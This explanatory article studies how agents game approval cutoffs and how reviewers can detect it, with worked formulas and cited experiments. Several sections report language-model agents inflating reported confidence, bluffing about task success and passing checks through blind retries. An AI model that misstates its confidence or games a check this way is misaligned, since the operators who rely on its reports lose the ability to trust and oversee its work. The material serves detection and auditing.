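# How agents game quality scores to clear approval thresholds, and how reviewers can detect it

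## Approval cutoffs, quality scores and Goodhart's law

An approval cutoff is the minimum score at which an organisation accepts work with little or no further checking. Organisations use cutoffs when they lack the resources to review everything carefully. In exams, the cutoff is the pass mark. In software, organisations increasingly use cutoffs to choose which answers or code changes from an AI system take effect before a person has read them.

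Approval cutoffs work in much the same way everywhere. An agent (a person, a firm or a program) produces a piece of work, and an evaluator (a person, a program or an AI model) gives it a numerical score. Work that scores at or above the cutoff goes through, and everything else goes to a reviewer, who can approve, correct or reject it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 10,000 outputs, such as decisions on insurance claims or repairs to a program. It gives each a whole-number score from 0 to 100 and approves those that score at least 80. An output that scores 80 takes effect at once, while one that scores 79 waits for a reviewer.

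True quality is how good the work actually is, such as whether a factual answer is right or whether a repair removes the fault without breaking something else. The quality score stands in for true quality, because establishing true quality for all 10,000 outputs would mean reviewing every one. The cutoff determines how the system uses the score. Raising it from 80 to 85 changes how much work a person reads, but not the outputs or their scores. So when bad work gets through, the evaluator may have scored it too high or someone may have set the cutoff too low, and these problems need different fixes.

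### Setting a cutoff from a target accuracy

Large language models, the AI systems that generate text, often give wrong answers with high confidence. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) built and tested a system that acts on an answer if its score is at or above a cutoff and otherwise sends it to a person.

Alves and Vermeersch used a small model, a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and took nearly all its questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which a given passage contains the answer. Their evaluator was a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state at the end of an answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on answers that a program had already marked against reference answers.

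To set the cutoff, the operator first decides how accurate the automated answers must be, say 95%. The operator then takes a validation sample, meaning answers with known marks that the classifier did not train on, and finds the lowest score at or above which at least 95% of the answers are correct. Choosing the lowest such score automates as much of the work as the target allows. On 10,705 validation answers, 81% of them correct, the 95% target gave a cutoff of 0.53, which automated 62.1% of the answers. Of those left for review, 43% were wrong, against 19% in the whole sample, so reviewers spent their time on answers that were more likely to be wrong.

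(A cutoff of 0.53 sounds barely better than a coin toss. The classifier was under-confident, so its scores ran well below the share of answers that were in fact correct. What matters for a gate is mostly how well the score ranks the answers.)

The 95% is an average over all answers above the cutoff, and answers near the cutoff are less accurate than that. Alves and Vermeersch also report how much work the gate automates at targets of 90% and 97%, and subtraction gives the accuracy of the answers between cutoffs. Roughly 92% of the answers between the 97% and 95% cutoffs were correct, compared with about 77% between the 95% and 90% cutoffs.

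Even "correct" is a measurement here. The marking program accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or overlapped with it closely enough, and it needed an extra rule on length so that copying out the whole passage would not count as correct. In practice, true quality is often just another score that takes more effort to produce and that people have more reason to trust.

The results come from one small model and essentially one dataset, and both authors work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study. The cutoff also worked less well on six other question-answering datasets, where the model got only 65% of the questions right. With the cutoff held at 0.5, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even when Alves and Vermeersch chose a new cutoff using the new answers, the gate could automate only 20.7% of them while meeting the 95% target. The model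 had nothing to gain from a high score, so gaming doesn't explain the drop. A cutoff can become less accurate simply because the work changes, and an auditor who finds a drop has to consider that explanation first. The experiment didn't test how well the gate would work against an agent that gains from passing it.

### Why a cutoff differs from a smooth reward

Suppose the illustrative system gave agents a fixed benefit $b$ for each point of score. An extra point would be worth $b$ whether it took an output from 40 to 41 or from 90 to 91. Under a cutoff, the agent receives a benefit $V$ only if the score is 80 or more. One more point is worth $V$ at 79 and nothing at any other score. An agent at 40 would need forty more points to receive any benefit, and an agent at 90 has no reason to improve.

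True quality does not jump at the cutoff. An output that scores 79 is on average almost as good as one that scores 80, yet the system treats them quite differently. A small error or deliberate increase in the score therefore matters most near the cutoff, where it is hardest to notice. Whether inflating the score is worthwhile depends on $V$ and on how much effort it takes to reach the cutoff.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe how such cutoffs affect organisations. They examine the English health service of the early 2000s, which published ratings of its hospitals and other units and put managers' jobs at risk over missed targets. A target pushes those below it to do better, but it also gives those above it a reason to let their performance slip back to the standard, so results crowd towards the target from both sides. Some of this is intended, as when an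 agent at 76 does another hour of honest work and reaches 81. A concentration of scores just past the cutoff (called bunching) can therefore come from honest effort as well as gaming.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about measures of this kind, began as an aside about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual reference is now a reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, which deals with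 British monetary policy after 1971.

In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The oil shock and property crash of 1973 and 1974 might alone have upset the old relationships. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The other measures had been through the same shocks, so they offered a rough comparison.

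The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart also credits Keith Hoskin, who had shown in 1996 how widely the idea applied. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much stronger, because it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote that a regularity will *tend* to collapse.

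Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell's writing on the evaluation of social programmes. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) quotes the 1976 version. According to the law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. This goes further than Goodhart's law because it also covers damage to the work being measured. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the children also got worse lessons.

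In an approval system, the regularity in Goodhart's law is the link between a score of 80 and good work, as observed in a validation sample. That link comes under pressure once approval depends on the score. Campbell adds that agents may then shift their effort towards whatever the evaluator can see. Goodhart's later account adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. A team that reports its automation rate to senior management is in much the same position.

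### When a measure fails, and by how much

These sentences don't specify when a measure will fail, how large the damage will be, or how anyone would find out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the name covers several distinct failures, which may make its meaning ambiguous. It is also wrong to apply the law to every measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure.

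Some recent mathematics makes the question of "when" more precise. Write $G$ for true quality, $M$ for the score, and $\xi = M - G$ for the discrepancy between them. The average true quality of approved work, with a cutoff at $c$, is then

$$E[G \mid M \ge c].$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of raising $c$ on this average depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose an evaluator is usually a few points out but occasionally gives an excellent score to nonsense. If such errors are more common than truly excellent work, most of the highest scores are errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which true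 quality has the heavier tail and selecting on the score stays useful. In the figures from Alves and Vermeersch, approved answers kept getting more accurate as the cutoff rose from 90% to 97%, so their gate was in the benign case over that range.

The effect of selecting on a score depends on how the discrepancy between score and true quality relates to true quality, as well as on the discrepancy's tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and gives an example in which the largest discrepancies go with the lowest quality. In that example, as selection on the score becomes more extreme, true quality falls towards zero while the discrepancy grows without limit. Gaming tends to produce this kind of dependence, because an agent gains most from inflating the score of work that would otherwise miss the cutoff. The theorems are of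 limited help to an operator, because they describe ever more extreme selection, whereas an approval system applies one fairly moderate cutoff. They also take the distribution of errors as given, when the worry is that agents will change it.

In the Alves and Vermeersch results, scaled to 10,000 answers, the gate approves 6,210, of which about 310 are wrong, and sends 3,790 to review, of which about 1,630 are wrong. If a change in the agent's behaviour lifted 300 of the wrong answers in the review group over the threshold, the gate would approve 6,510 answers with about 610 errors. Accuracy among approved answers would fall from 95% to just under 91%, while the automation rate would rise from 62% to 65%, which looks like progress. The validation report would still show 95%, because it describes answers from before the change. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that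 a proxy needs validation under the pressures it will face in use.

### Gaming without intent

Gaming means raising the score without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, an agent games the score if it leaves a fault in place but goes from 74 to 81 by adding a confident summary, even if it has always written summaries and doesn't know that the evaluator favors them. Reaching 81 by repairing the fault would be improvement. When the agent is an AI system trained or told to obtain a high score, gaming is usually called reward hacking.

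Bevan and Hood define gaming more narrowly, as "reactive subversion". In their account, it comes only from people with a motive. Most are managers who share the centre's goals but will play the system given reason and opportunity, and a rarer group don't share those goals. This definition suits an inquiry into managers' conduct better than it suits an approval system, because scores can become less accurate measures of quality even when everyone involved is honest.

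Smaldino and McElreath show how research methods can get worse even when nobody cheats. In their model, laboratories compete for positions on the strength of their publications, and newer laboratories copy the methods of successful ones. Careless methods spread because they yield more publishable results. As evidence from real science, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. Average power for small effects was 0.24, and it had not improved over about five decades despite published appeals for larger studies. These figures fit the model but do not prove it, since researchers who knowingly cut corners could produce them too.

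Something similar can happen when a software team tries twenty versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest approval rate. That version may produce better work, or it may produce work that the evaluator overrates, even if no one on the team wanted that. A definition of gaming that required intent would exclude this case, even though the bad work would still reach users. Intent still matters when deciding how to respond to the people or agents involved.

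A reviewer cannot tell from the approval figures alone which of these has happened. Bevan and Hood list four situations that a central authority cannot tell apart when a unit reports that it has met its targets, unless the authority already knows what sort of managers it is dealing with. Performance may be good throughout. It may be good where it is measured but unacceptably poor elsewhere. The unit may have reported accurate numbers but met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many local health bodies to refuse bookings more than 48 hours ahead. Or the unit may have missed the target and altered the data. In the illustrative system, a report that 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs scored 80 or more would look the same in all four cases.

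## Calculating whether a cutoff rewards a false score

An agent benefits from overstating its score when it gains more from approval than it loses by overstating. This is easiest to calculate when the score is a confidence report, the agent's own stated probability that its work is correct. Alves and Vermeersch took their scores from the model's internal state, so the model never had to state a number. Other systems ask the agent how sure it is, which lets it report a higher probability than it believes.

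### Paying for accurate forecasts

An operator who asks for confidence reports can reward the accurate ones. A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts under which stating one's true belief pays best, if nothing else depends on the statement. The best-known example is the Brier score, which deducts the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Let $r$ be the reported probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the work turns out to be correct and 0 if it does not. The agent receives

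$$S(r,y) = 1-(r-y)^2.$$

An agent that reports 0.90 therefore gets 0.99 if its work is correct and 0.19 if it is wrong. If the agent actually believes the probability is $q$, its expected payment is

$$q\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-r^2] \;=\; 1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=q$. An honest report therefore has the highest expected score, and a misstatement of size $d$ lowers the expected score by exactly $d^2$. An agent whose belief is 0.80 has an expected score of 0.84 if it reports 0.80 and 0.83 if it reports 0.90. Small misstatements have almost no effect, since a misstatement of 0.01 lowers the expected score by 0.0001.

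### When crossing the line pays

Now suppose the same report also decides whether the work gets through. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out what happens to honesty in that case. Let $b$ be the extra benefit from landing on the right side of the line, and let $\eta$ be the weight on the Brier score, so that a misstatement of size $d$ costs $\eta d^2$. An agent whose true belief lies $d$ below the line can report the line itself. It gains $b$ and loses $\eta d^2$, so crossing pays whenever

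$$b > \eta d^2.$$

An agent gets the full benefit $b$ as soon as its reported score reaches the cutoff, while the penalty for misstating its belief starts near zero and grows slowly with the size of the misstatement. The agent therefore gains by overstating any belief less than $\sqrt{b/\eta}$ below the cutoff, where $\eta$ is the weight on the penalty. Raising $\eta$ narrows this band but never eliminates it, however small the benefit, and halving its width requires four times the weight.

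With $\eta = 1$, $b = 0.05$ and a cutoff of 0.90, the band runs from about 0.68 to 0.90, because the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22. An agent whose honest score is 0.85 loses 0.0025 by reporting 0.90 and gains 0.05. At 0.70 the loss is 0.04, which is still less than the gain. At 0.60 the loss is 0.09, so the agent does better to tell the truth and go to review. Agents inside the band report exactly 0.90, because a higher report would increase the loss without increasing the gain.

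The reports should therefore show a spike at 0.90 and a gap below it. If agents' beliefs about 10,000 outputs were accurate and spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00, honest reporting would put 2,000 outputs at or above the cutoff, and 95% of those would be correct. With the incentive in place, agents would report about 4,470 more at exactly 0.90. The gate would then approve roughly 6,470 outputs, 84% of them correct, and no report would fall between 0.68 and 0.90. Real data would be messier because agents misjudge both the prize and their own accuracy, so later tests for bunching look for a blurred version of this pattern.

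Finding $b$ is the hard part in practice. It is the benefit of automatic approval over review, which may be much less than the full value of approval. If approved work is worth 0.10 to an agent and a reviewer would have passed half of it anyway, $b$ is only 0.05 (ignoring any delay). An AI system may receive no payment, in which case $b/\eta$ is how much its training rewarded getting approval relative to being accurate. Few operators will know that ratio for a model they bought from someone else.

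Partial checking can also weaken the penalty. If an operator checks and scores only one output in ten, the expected penalty for a misstatement falls to a tenth of $\eta d^2$. In the example, the band would widen from 0.22 to 0.71, reaching down to beliefs of about 0.19. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by dividing each payment by the probability of a check, which multiplies payments by ten when one output in ten is checked. This restores the average incentive but makes individual payments more variable. In their web-search test, checking one output in ten raised the variance of payments to about 15 times its level under full checking.

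### Allowing for the inflation

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves a general version of this result for strictly proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for instance, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With the same weight and prize, the band below 0.90 would be narrower, starting at about 0.79 instead of the Brier score's 0.68. The two scores run on different scales, however, so using equal weights does not give quite a like-for-like comparison.

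An operator who knows the width of the band can raise the cutoff by that amount. In an example from Lovén and Tarkoma, the operator wants to approve work with at least a 0.40 chance of success, and $b/\eta$ is 0.09. The band is then 0.30 wide, so the operator sets the cutoff at 0.70. Agents with beliefs between 0.40 and 0.70 all report 0.70 and are approved. Those below 0.40 would lose more by lying than they would gain from approval, so the gate approves exactly the work it should. The inflated reports do no harm unless someone uses them for another purpose, such as a clinician who would be misled by reading them as real probabilities.

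By the same logic, the cutoff of 0.90 in the earlier example works perfectly for an operator who wants to approve everything above 0.68. An operator who wants the line at 0.90 would need a cutoff of about 1.12, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a cutoff of 1.00 would let in beliefs down to about 0.78. A Brier-scored gate can separate work at 0.90 only if $b/\eta$ is at most $(1-0.90)^2$, or 0.01, which is a fifth of the ratio in the example. High accuracy targets are the hardest to protect this way because they leave the least room to raise the cutoff.

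Lovén and Tarkoma also show that when the operator controls only approval, the only rules that keep every report honest are those that ignore the report. So inflated confidence doesn't by itself mean that someone chose the cutoff badly. Payment rules that cancel the benefit of approval can restore honesty, but the operator must then control payments as well as approval. These results are purely theoretical, with no test on AI agents, and they assume a single encounter and an operator who knows the agent's $b/\eta$.

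This calculation assumes that small lies carry small penalties. If any misstatement carried a fixed penalty larger than $b$, such as the loss of all future work, no agent would lie to clear the cutoff. The same calculation applies to a score that an outside evaluator assigns, if we replace $\eta d^2$ with the effort and risk of inflating that score. Adding a confident summary to a repair involves very little of either, whereas faking a test result may carry a large risk even if it adds few points.

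### Do language models follow the incentive?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models inflate their confidence when they must work out the incentive themselves, without a calculation tool. They used 200 queries from AgentWebBench, a test of agents that retrieve material from the web. Six agents answered each query, two each on Qwen3-8B, the smaller Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system forwarded the material from the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

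The experimenters kept each agent's material, supporting evidence and initial confidence fixed, so that only the reported number could change. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three descriptions of the payoffs. In the neutral version, they just asked again, to control for ordinary variation in the model's answers. The second version rewarded only selection, and the third added a Brier score. They collected 1,200 reports for each version.

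| Payoffs described to the agent | Change in average confidence, against neutral | Eligible agents that crossed into the top two | Average distance from initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% | 0.225 |

Agents were eligible if their initial confidence had left them outside the top two. The rise of 0.218 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.196 to 0.249, so chance is a poor explanation. The scoring rule removed about two-thirds of the average inflation but only about half of the crossings. This fits the theory that a penalty on squared distance discourages large lies much more than small ones.

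The zero in the neutral row may reflect how the experimenters defined a crossing. Asking again moved reports up or down by 0.185 on average, so it would be odd if no agent had crossed the threshold. The comparison between the other two rows doesn't depend on this zero.

The experiment also can't show whether models stop lying when the formula's condition fails. Both the prize and the weight on the Brier score were 1, so the condition becomes $1 > d^2$, which holds for practically any misstatement. An agent that maximised its payoff would have crossed every time, but the models crossed only 51.6% of the time. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report without marking the best one. Crossing under the Brier score rose to 75.3%. Some of the restraint in the first test may therefore have come from poor arithmetic rather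 than honesty, in which case more capable models would cross more often.

Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate simulation, a program took each agent's frozen belief and chose the report that earned the highest reward under selection and the Brier score. DeepSeek's initial beliefs were by far the most accurate of the three models', yet its reports moved furthest from those beliefs, by 0.668 on average compared with about 0.2 for the two Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn that this doesn't show DeepSeek is more strategic, because an agent that knows its material is irrelevant starts further below the cutoff and has to raise its report more to reach it. Selecting agents on these reports instead of their frozen beliefs also made the search results worse, lowering their score from 0.453 to 0.328 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.

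In a contest for two places, the cutoff is whatever the second-best agent reports, so it moves when other agents inflate their scores, and there is no fixed number at which reports should cluster. Each agent that gets in also pushes another out, so the amount of approved work stays constant, whereas under a fixed cutoff every agent that crosses adds to the total. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models inflate their confidence when selection depends on it, but weaker evidence of how much they would inflate to reach a published cutoff of 0.90, where a small lie that just clears the cutoff is enough.

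### When reputation is the only restraint

Many agents are not rewarded for reporting their confidence accurately, and only the prospect of losing the user's trust, if anything, deters them from misreporting it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation as a two-round game between an AI agent and a user.

In each round, the user has a task worth 1. Doing it personally takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds. Delegating it to the agent costs a fee of 0.10, but the agent may fail. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (a 0.85 chance of success) or hard (a 0.15 chance), then reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Delegating is better for the user than doing the task personally when the chance of success minus the 0.10 fee exceeds 0.50, so the break-even chance of success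 is 0.60.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, where a strategic agent reports whatever earns the most in fees. The user also doesn't know whether the agent is able, in which case 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, in which case only 20% are. The user revises both beliefs after each round but sees a success or failure only after delegating.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by departing from. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. The user then takes every report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and attributes any failure to bad luck, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing if it fails.

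How far reputation restrains an agent depends on how much trust it has to lose. Arghal and colleagues work this out for a user who delegates after a high report and not after a low one. If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, it always claims high confidence on hard tasks, however much it cares about the future. If one failure would end the user's trust, a bluff gains this round's fee and risks the next one. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent puts on the current round and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so it pays on every hard task when

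$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta),$$

which means when $\delta$ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It never stops altogether, because a user who knew that it never bluffed would go back to treating failures as bad luck. There is also a narrow set of cases in which accepting a high report costs the agent its reputation even if it succeeds, and there it bluffs every time only if it cares more about the current fee than the next one.

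These results imply that trust can make reports worse. Where reputation restrains an agent, the agent usually bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because the user is more willing to forgive a failure. An operator who relaxes checks on an agent with a good record may therefore make it safer for the agent to inflate its scores.

An agent may also under-report, claiming low confidence on an easy task, though here this is more a theoretical possibility than a practical worry. It benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents always report easy tasks as high, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. Even then, an agent that hides its easy tasks also claims high confidence on some of its hard ones.

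### What a model did in the Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a mistaken belief. They created 100 situations by varying the user's trust in the model's honesty and ability, and the weight on the current round. In each situation, they asked the model about an easy task and a hard task 20 times each, which gave 3,999 usable answers in total.

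The model was told it had only a 15% chance of completing the hard tasks, but it claimed high confidence on 56% of them. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so it under-reported too rarely to test the theory about under-reporting. In the 16 situations where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time and the current round mattered most, it bluffed 72% of the time. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance of delegation at only 68% on average. It also behaved as if one failure could destroy its reputation, even when its reputation was secure. This caution made it more honest than a well-informed strategic agent would have been.

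The 56% rate came from a prompt that told the model it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff, so it does not measure spontaneous lying. Across five versions of the prompt, the rate ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results use the version that produced the least bluffing. The experiment shows that this model can follow the incentive when someone points it out. An approval system that describes its own cutoff and rewards to an agent comes fairly close to pointing out the incentive.

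A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues asked each question twice, once plainly and once inside the game. Average confidence rose from 0.822 to 0.858 in the game, while accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5%, so the gap between them doubled. More of that change came from worse answers than from higher reported confidence, and the cause of the worse answers is unknown. Among answers with a reported confidence of 0.90 or more, which matter most to an approval system, 86.8% were correct when the model answered plainly, against 74.0% inside the game. An operator who had validated a 0.90 cutoff on plain answers would therefore have approved errors at about twice the expected rate.

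Inside the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and they did not cluster at the user's break-even point of 0.60. The earlier formula predicts a spike at that point because a scoring rule penalizes bigger lies more. In this game, no payment depends on the size of the exaggeration, so stopping there had little advantage. An auditor who looks only for scores just above the cutoff could miss such agents. Round numbers also complicate detection, because many operators choose a round cutoff and 94% of the reports inside the game were multiples of 0.1, against 10% of the plain reports.

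Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user loses from the reporting in the first test, compared with honest reporting. They measured the loss as a share of what the user gains by having an honest agent instead of none. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of that gain. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer carry, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent lied could not recover that part. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would do better with no agent unless about 64% of them were able.

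Arghal and colleagues calculated these losses from the model's measured behaviour in the first round, because no human user took part. For the second round, which accounts for about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss, they assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence, as the theory predicts. The model was more cautious in the first round than the theory predicts, so the 68% may be too high.

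### From these experiments to a real approval cutoff

This game is closer to an approval gate than the contest for two places is, because the user has a fixed break-even point of 0.60. But a well-informed user compares that point with an estimate of the chance of success, adjusted for the agent's record and possible lying. A fixed gate compares the report itself with the cutoff, without either adjustment, so it is in the position of the trusting user, who bears the larger loss. However, an operator can check outputs the gate rejected, while the user in the game learns nothing about a task the agent never attempted.

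Neither experiment combines a known cutoff, a measured prize and a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The predicted spike at 0.90 and gap between 0.68 and 0.90 therefore remain untested on language models. A direct test would hold the cutoff fixed, vary $b/\eta$, and check whether the lower edge of the gap moves with $\sqrt{b/\eta}$.

There also appears to be no published field study of AI agents' scores at a real approval cutoff, so how those scores are distributed around one is still unknown. The closest is *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up where coding agents acted through employees' accounts. It looks at the merge gate, the point at which someone must approve a change before it joins the main program, and examines how well approval records serve as evidence of compliance when an agent may be behind the account. It therefore covers who gave the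 approval, not how a score reached a threshold. The paper also notes that GitHub's reviewing agent can approve changes, while Anthropic's agents comment on nearly every internal change without approving any.

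## Finding how a score can rise without the work improving

In most approval systems the agent doesn't report its own score, so it can't just state a higher number, as it could when reporting its confidence. The score can still reach 80 without the work improving. The cause may be the agent, the people who run it, the process that trained it, or the evaluator. Most of the ways this happens don't require intent. Some leave traces in the scores, while others leave them only in the record of how the agent produced the work.

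### Stopping once the score reaches the cutoff

An agent that can see its score, or estimate it from its own tests, may stop as soon as the work qualifies. This is a borderline case of gaming, because work that honestly reaches 80 deserves that score. The user loses any improvements that further work would have made, including repairs to things the evaluator doesn't check. An instruction to finish when the tests pass is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

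The loss can be large or nothing at all. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents on a benchmark of real software faults. They scored the repair as it stood after each command, using tests the agent never saw, and so could compare the final repair with the one the agent would have submitted if it had stopped after its own tests passed. The change in the share of faults fixed is

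$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta,$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have gone on to change its repair, and $\delta$ is how much more often those changes fix a repair than break it. With one set of tools, the model Qwen3.6-27B changed its repair in only 10% of stopped runs, and stopping early would have lost 0.3 percentage points. With another set it changed 40% of them, and the loss was 2.8 points. For a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more repairs than they fixed, so stopping early helped.

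These agents had no cutoff to clear, and they mostly kept working after their first passing test. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands. The experiment therefore measures what would be lost by stopping at that point, but gives little evidence of how often an agent with something to gain would stop there. An agent that did would leave scores clustered just above 80 and run records that end right after the first passing check.

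### Retrying until a noisy score passes

Many evaluators score the same work differently each time, so unchanged work can eventually pass if an agent or someone's automatic retry script keeps resubmitting it.

Suppose true quality is 70, the scoring noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and each scoring is independent of the last. The cutoff of 80 is then one standard deviation above the true value, so the chance of passing on one attempt is

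$$p = P(Z \ge 1) = 0.159,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The chance of passing within $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 50% for four attempts and 97% for twenty. With $\varphi$ for the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to its left, the average accepted score is

$$70 + 10\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 85.3,$$

and the share of accepted scores between 80 and 82 is

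$$\frac{\Phi(1.2)-\Phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 27\%.$$

So the approved work scores 85 on average, but its true quality is still 70. The gate also stops separating good work from mediocre work. On a single attempt, work with a true quality of 85 passes 69% of the time, compared with 16% for work at 70. With twenty attempts allowed, nearly all of the better work passes, but so does 97% of the worse work.

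What an auditor sees depends on which scores the system keeps. For 10,000 such items, the expected numbers on either side of the cutoff are:

| What the system records | Scores from 78 to 80 | Scores from 80 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per item | 532 | 436 |
| Up to 20 attempts, last score only | 20 | 2,660 |
| Up to 20 attempts, every score | 3,250 | 2,660 |

If the system overwrites old scores, the number of scores jumps sharply at the cutoff of 80. If it keeps them all, the scores form an ordinary bell curve around 70 with no jump, but reviewers can detect the retries because there are about 61,000 scores for 10,000 items. Scoring the accepted items once more would also expose the retries, because the new scores would average 70 and 84% of them would fall below the cutoff.

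A standard deviation of 10 is probably high for a judge model (an AI model that grades work). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had AI judges score 977 essays from a Brazilian exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repetition alone contributed a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 on a 100-point scale. With that much noise, work at 70 would pass within twenty attempts only 19% of the time, but work at 76 would pass 98% of the time. Retrying without changes would then mostly help work that was already close to passing.

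Judges also make errors that repeat. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Resubmitting the work doesn't correct errors like these.

### Retrying with new work each time

Often the agent produces a fresh attempt after each rejection, and then retrying can do real good. Let $p$ now be the chance that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct attempt and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most $N$ attempts is

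$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr].$$

With invented values of $p=0.3$, $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, one attempt gives a correct accepted answer 27% of the time and ten attempts give one 78% of the time. More attempts can raise this chance to at most $a/s$, or 79%. The accuracy of accepted answers is also 79%, however many attempts the agent makes. On tasks of equal difficulty, retries therefore produce more correct accepted answers without making the approved work less accurate.

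The result changes when tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose half the tasks are like these and on the other half an attempt is right only 2% of the time. If each task gets one attempt, hard tasks seldom pass, so they make up a small part of what the gate approves, and 63% of approved answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually passes, usually because the evaluator makes a mistake, and accuracy among approved answers falls to 47%.

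*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical answers. When human experts rechecked answers that a program had accepted, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found something similar in programming, where the evaluator was a limited set of tests and a much fuller set stood in for true quality. Once they put a price on wrongly accepted programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with computing time free. For weak models and costly errors it was sometimes zero. (Researchers who try one analysis after another until a result is significant are doing much the same thing.)

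The number of attempts is therefore evidence about quality, and an operator who keeps only the final score loses that evidence. The run record may contain more. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent passed through behaviour such as retrying blindly, undoing earlier progress or skipping verification. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The label describes how the agent worked, so a Lucky Pass may still be a good repair.

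### Choosing the best of many attempts

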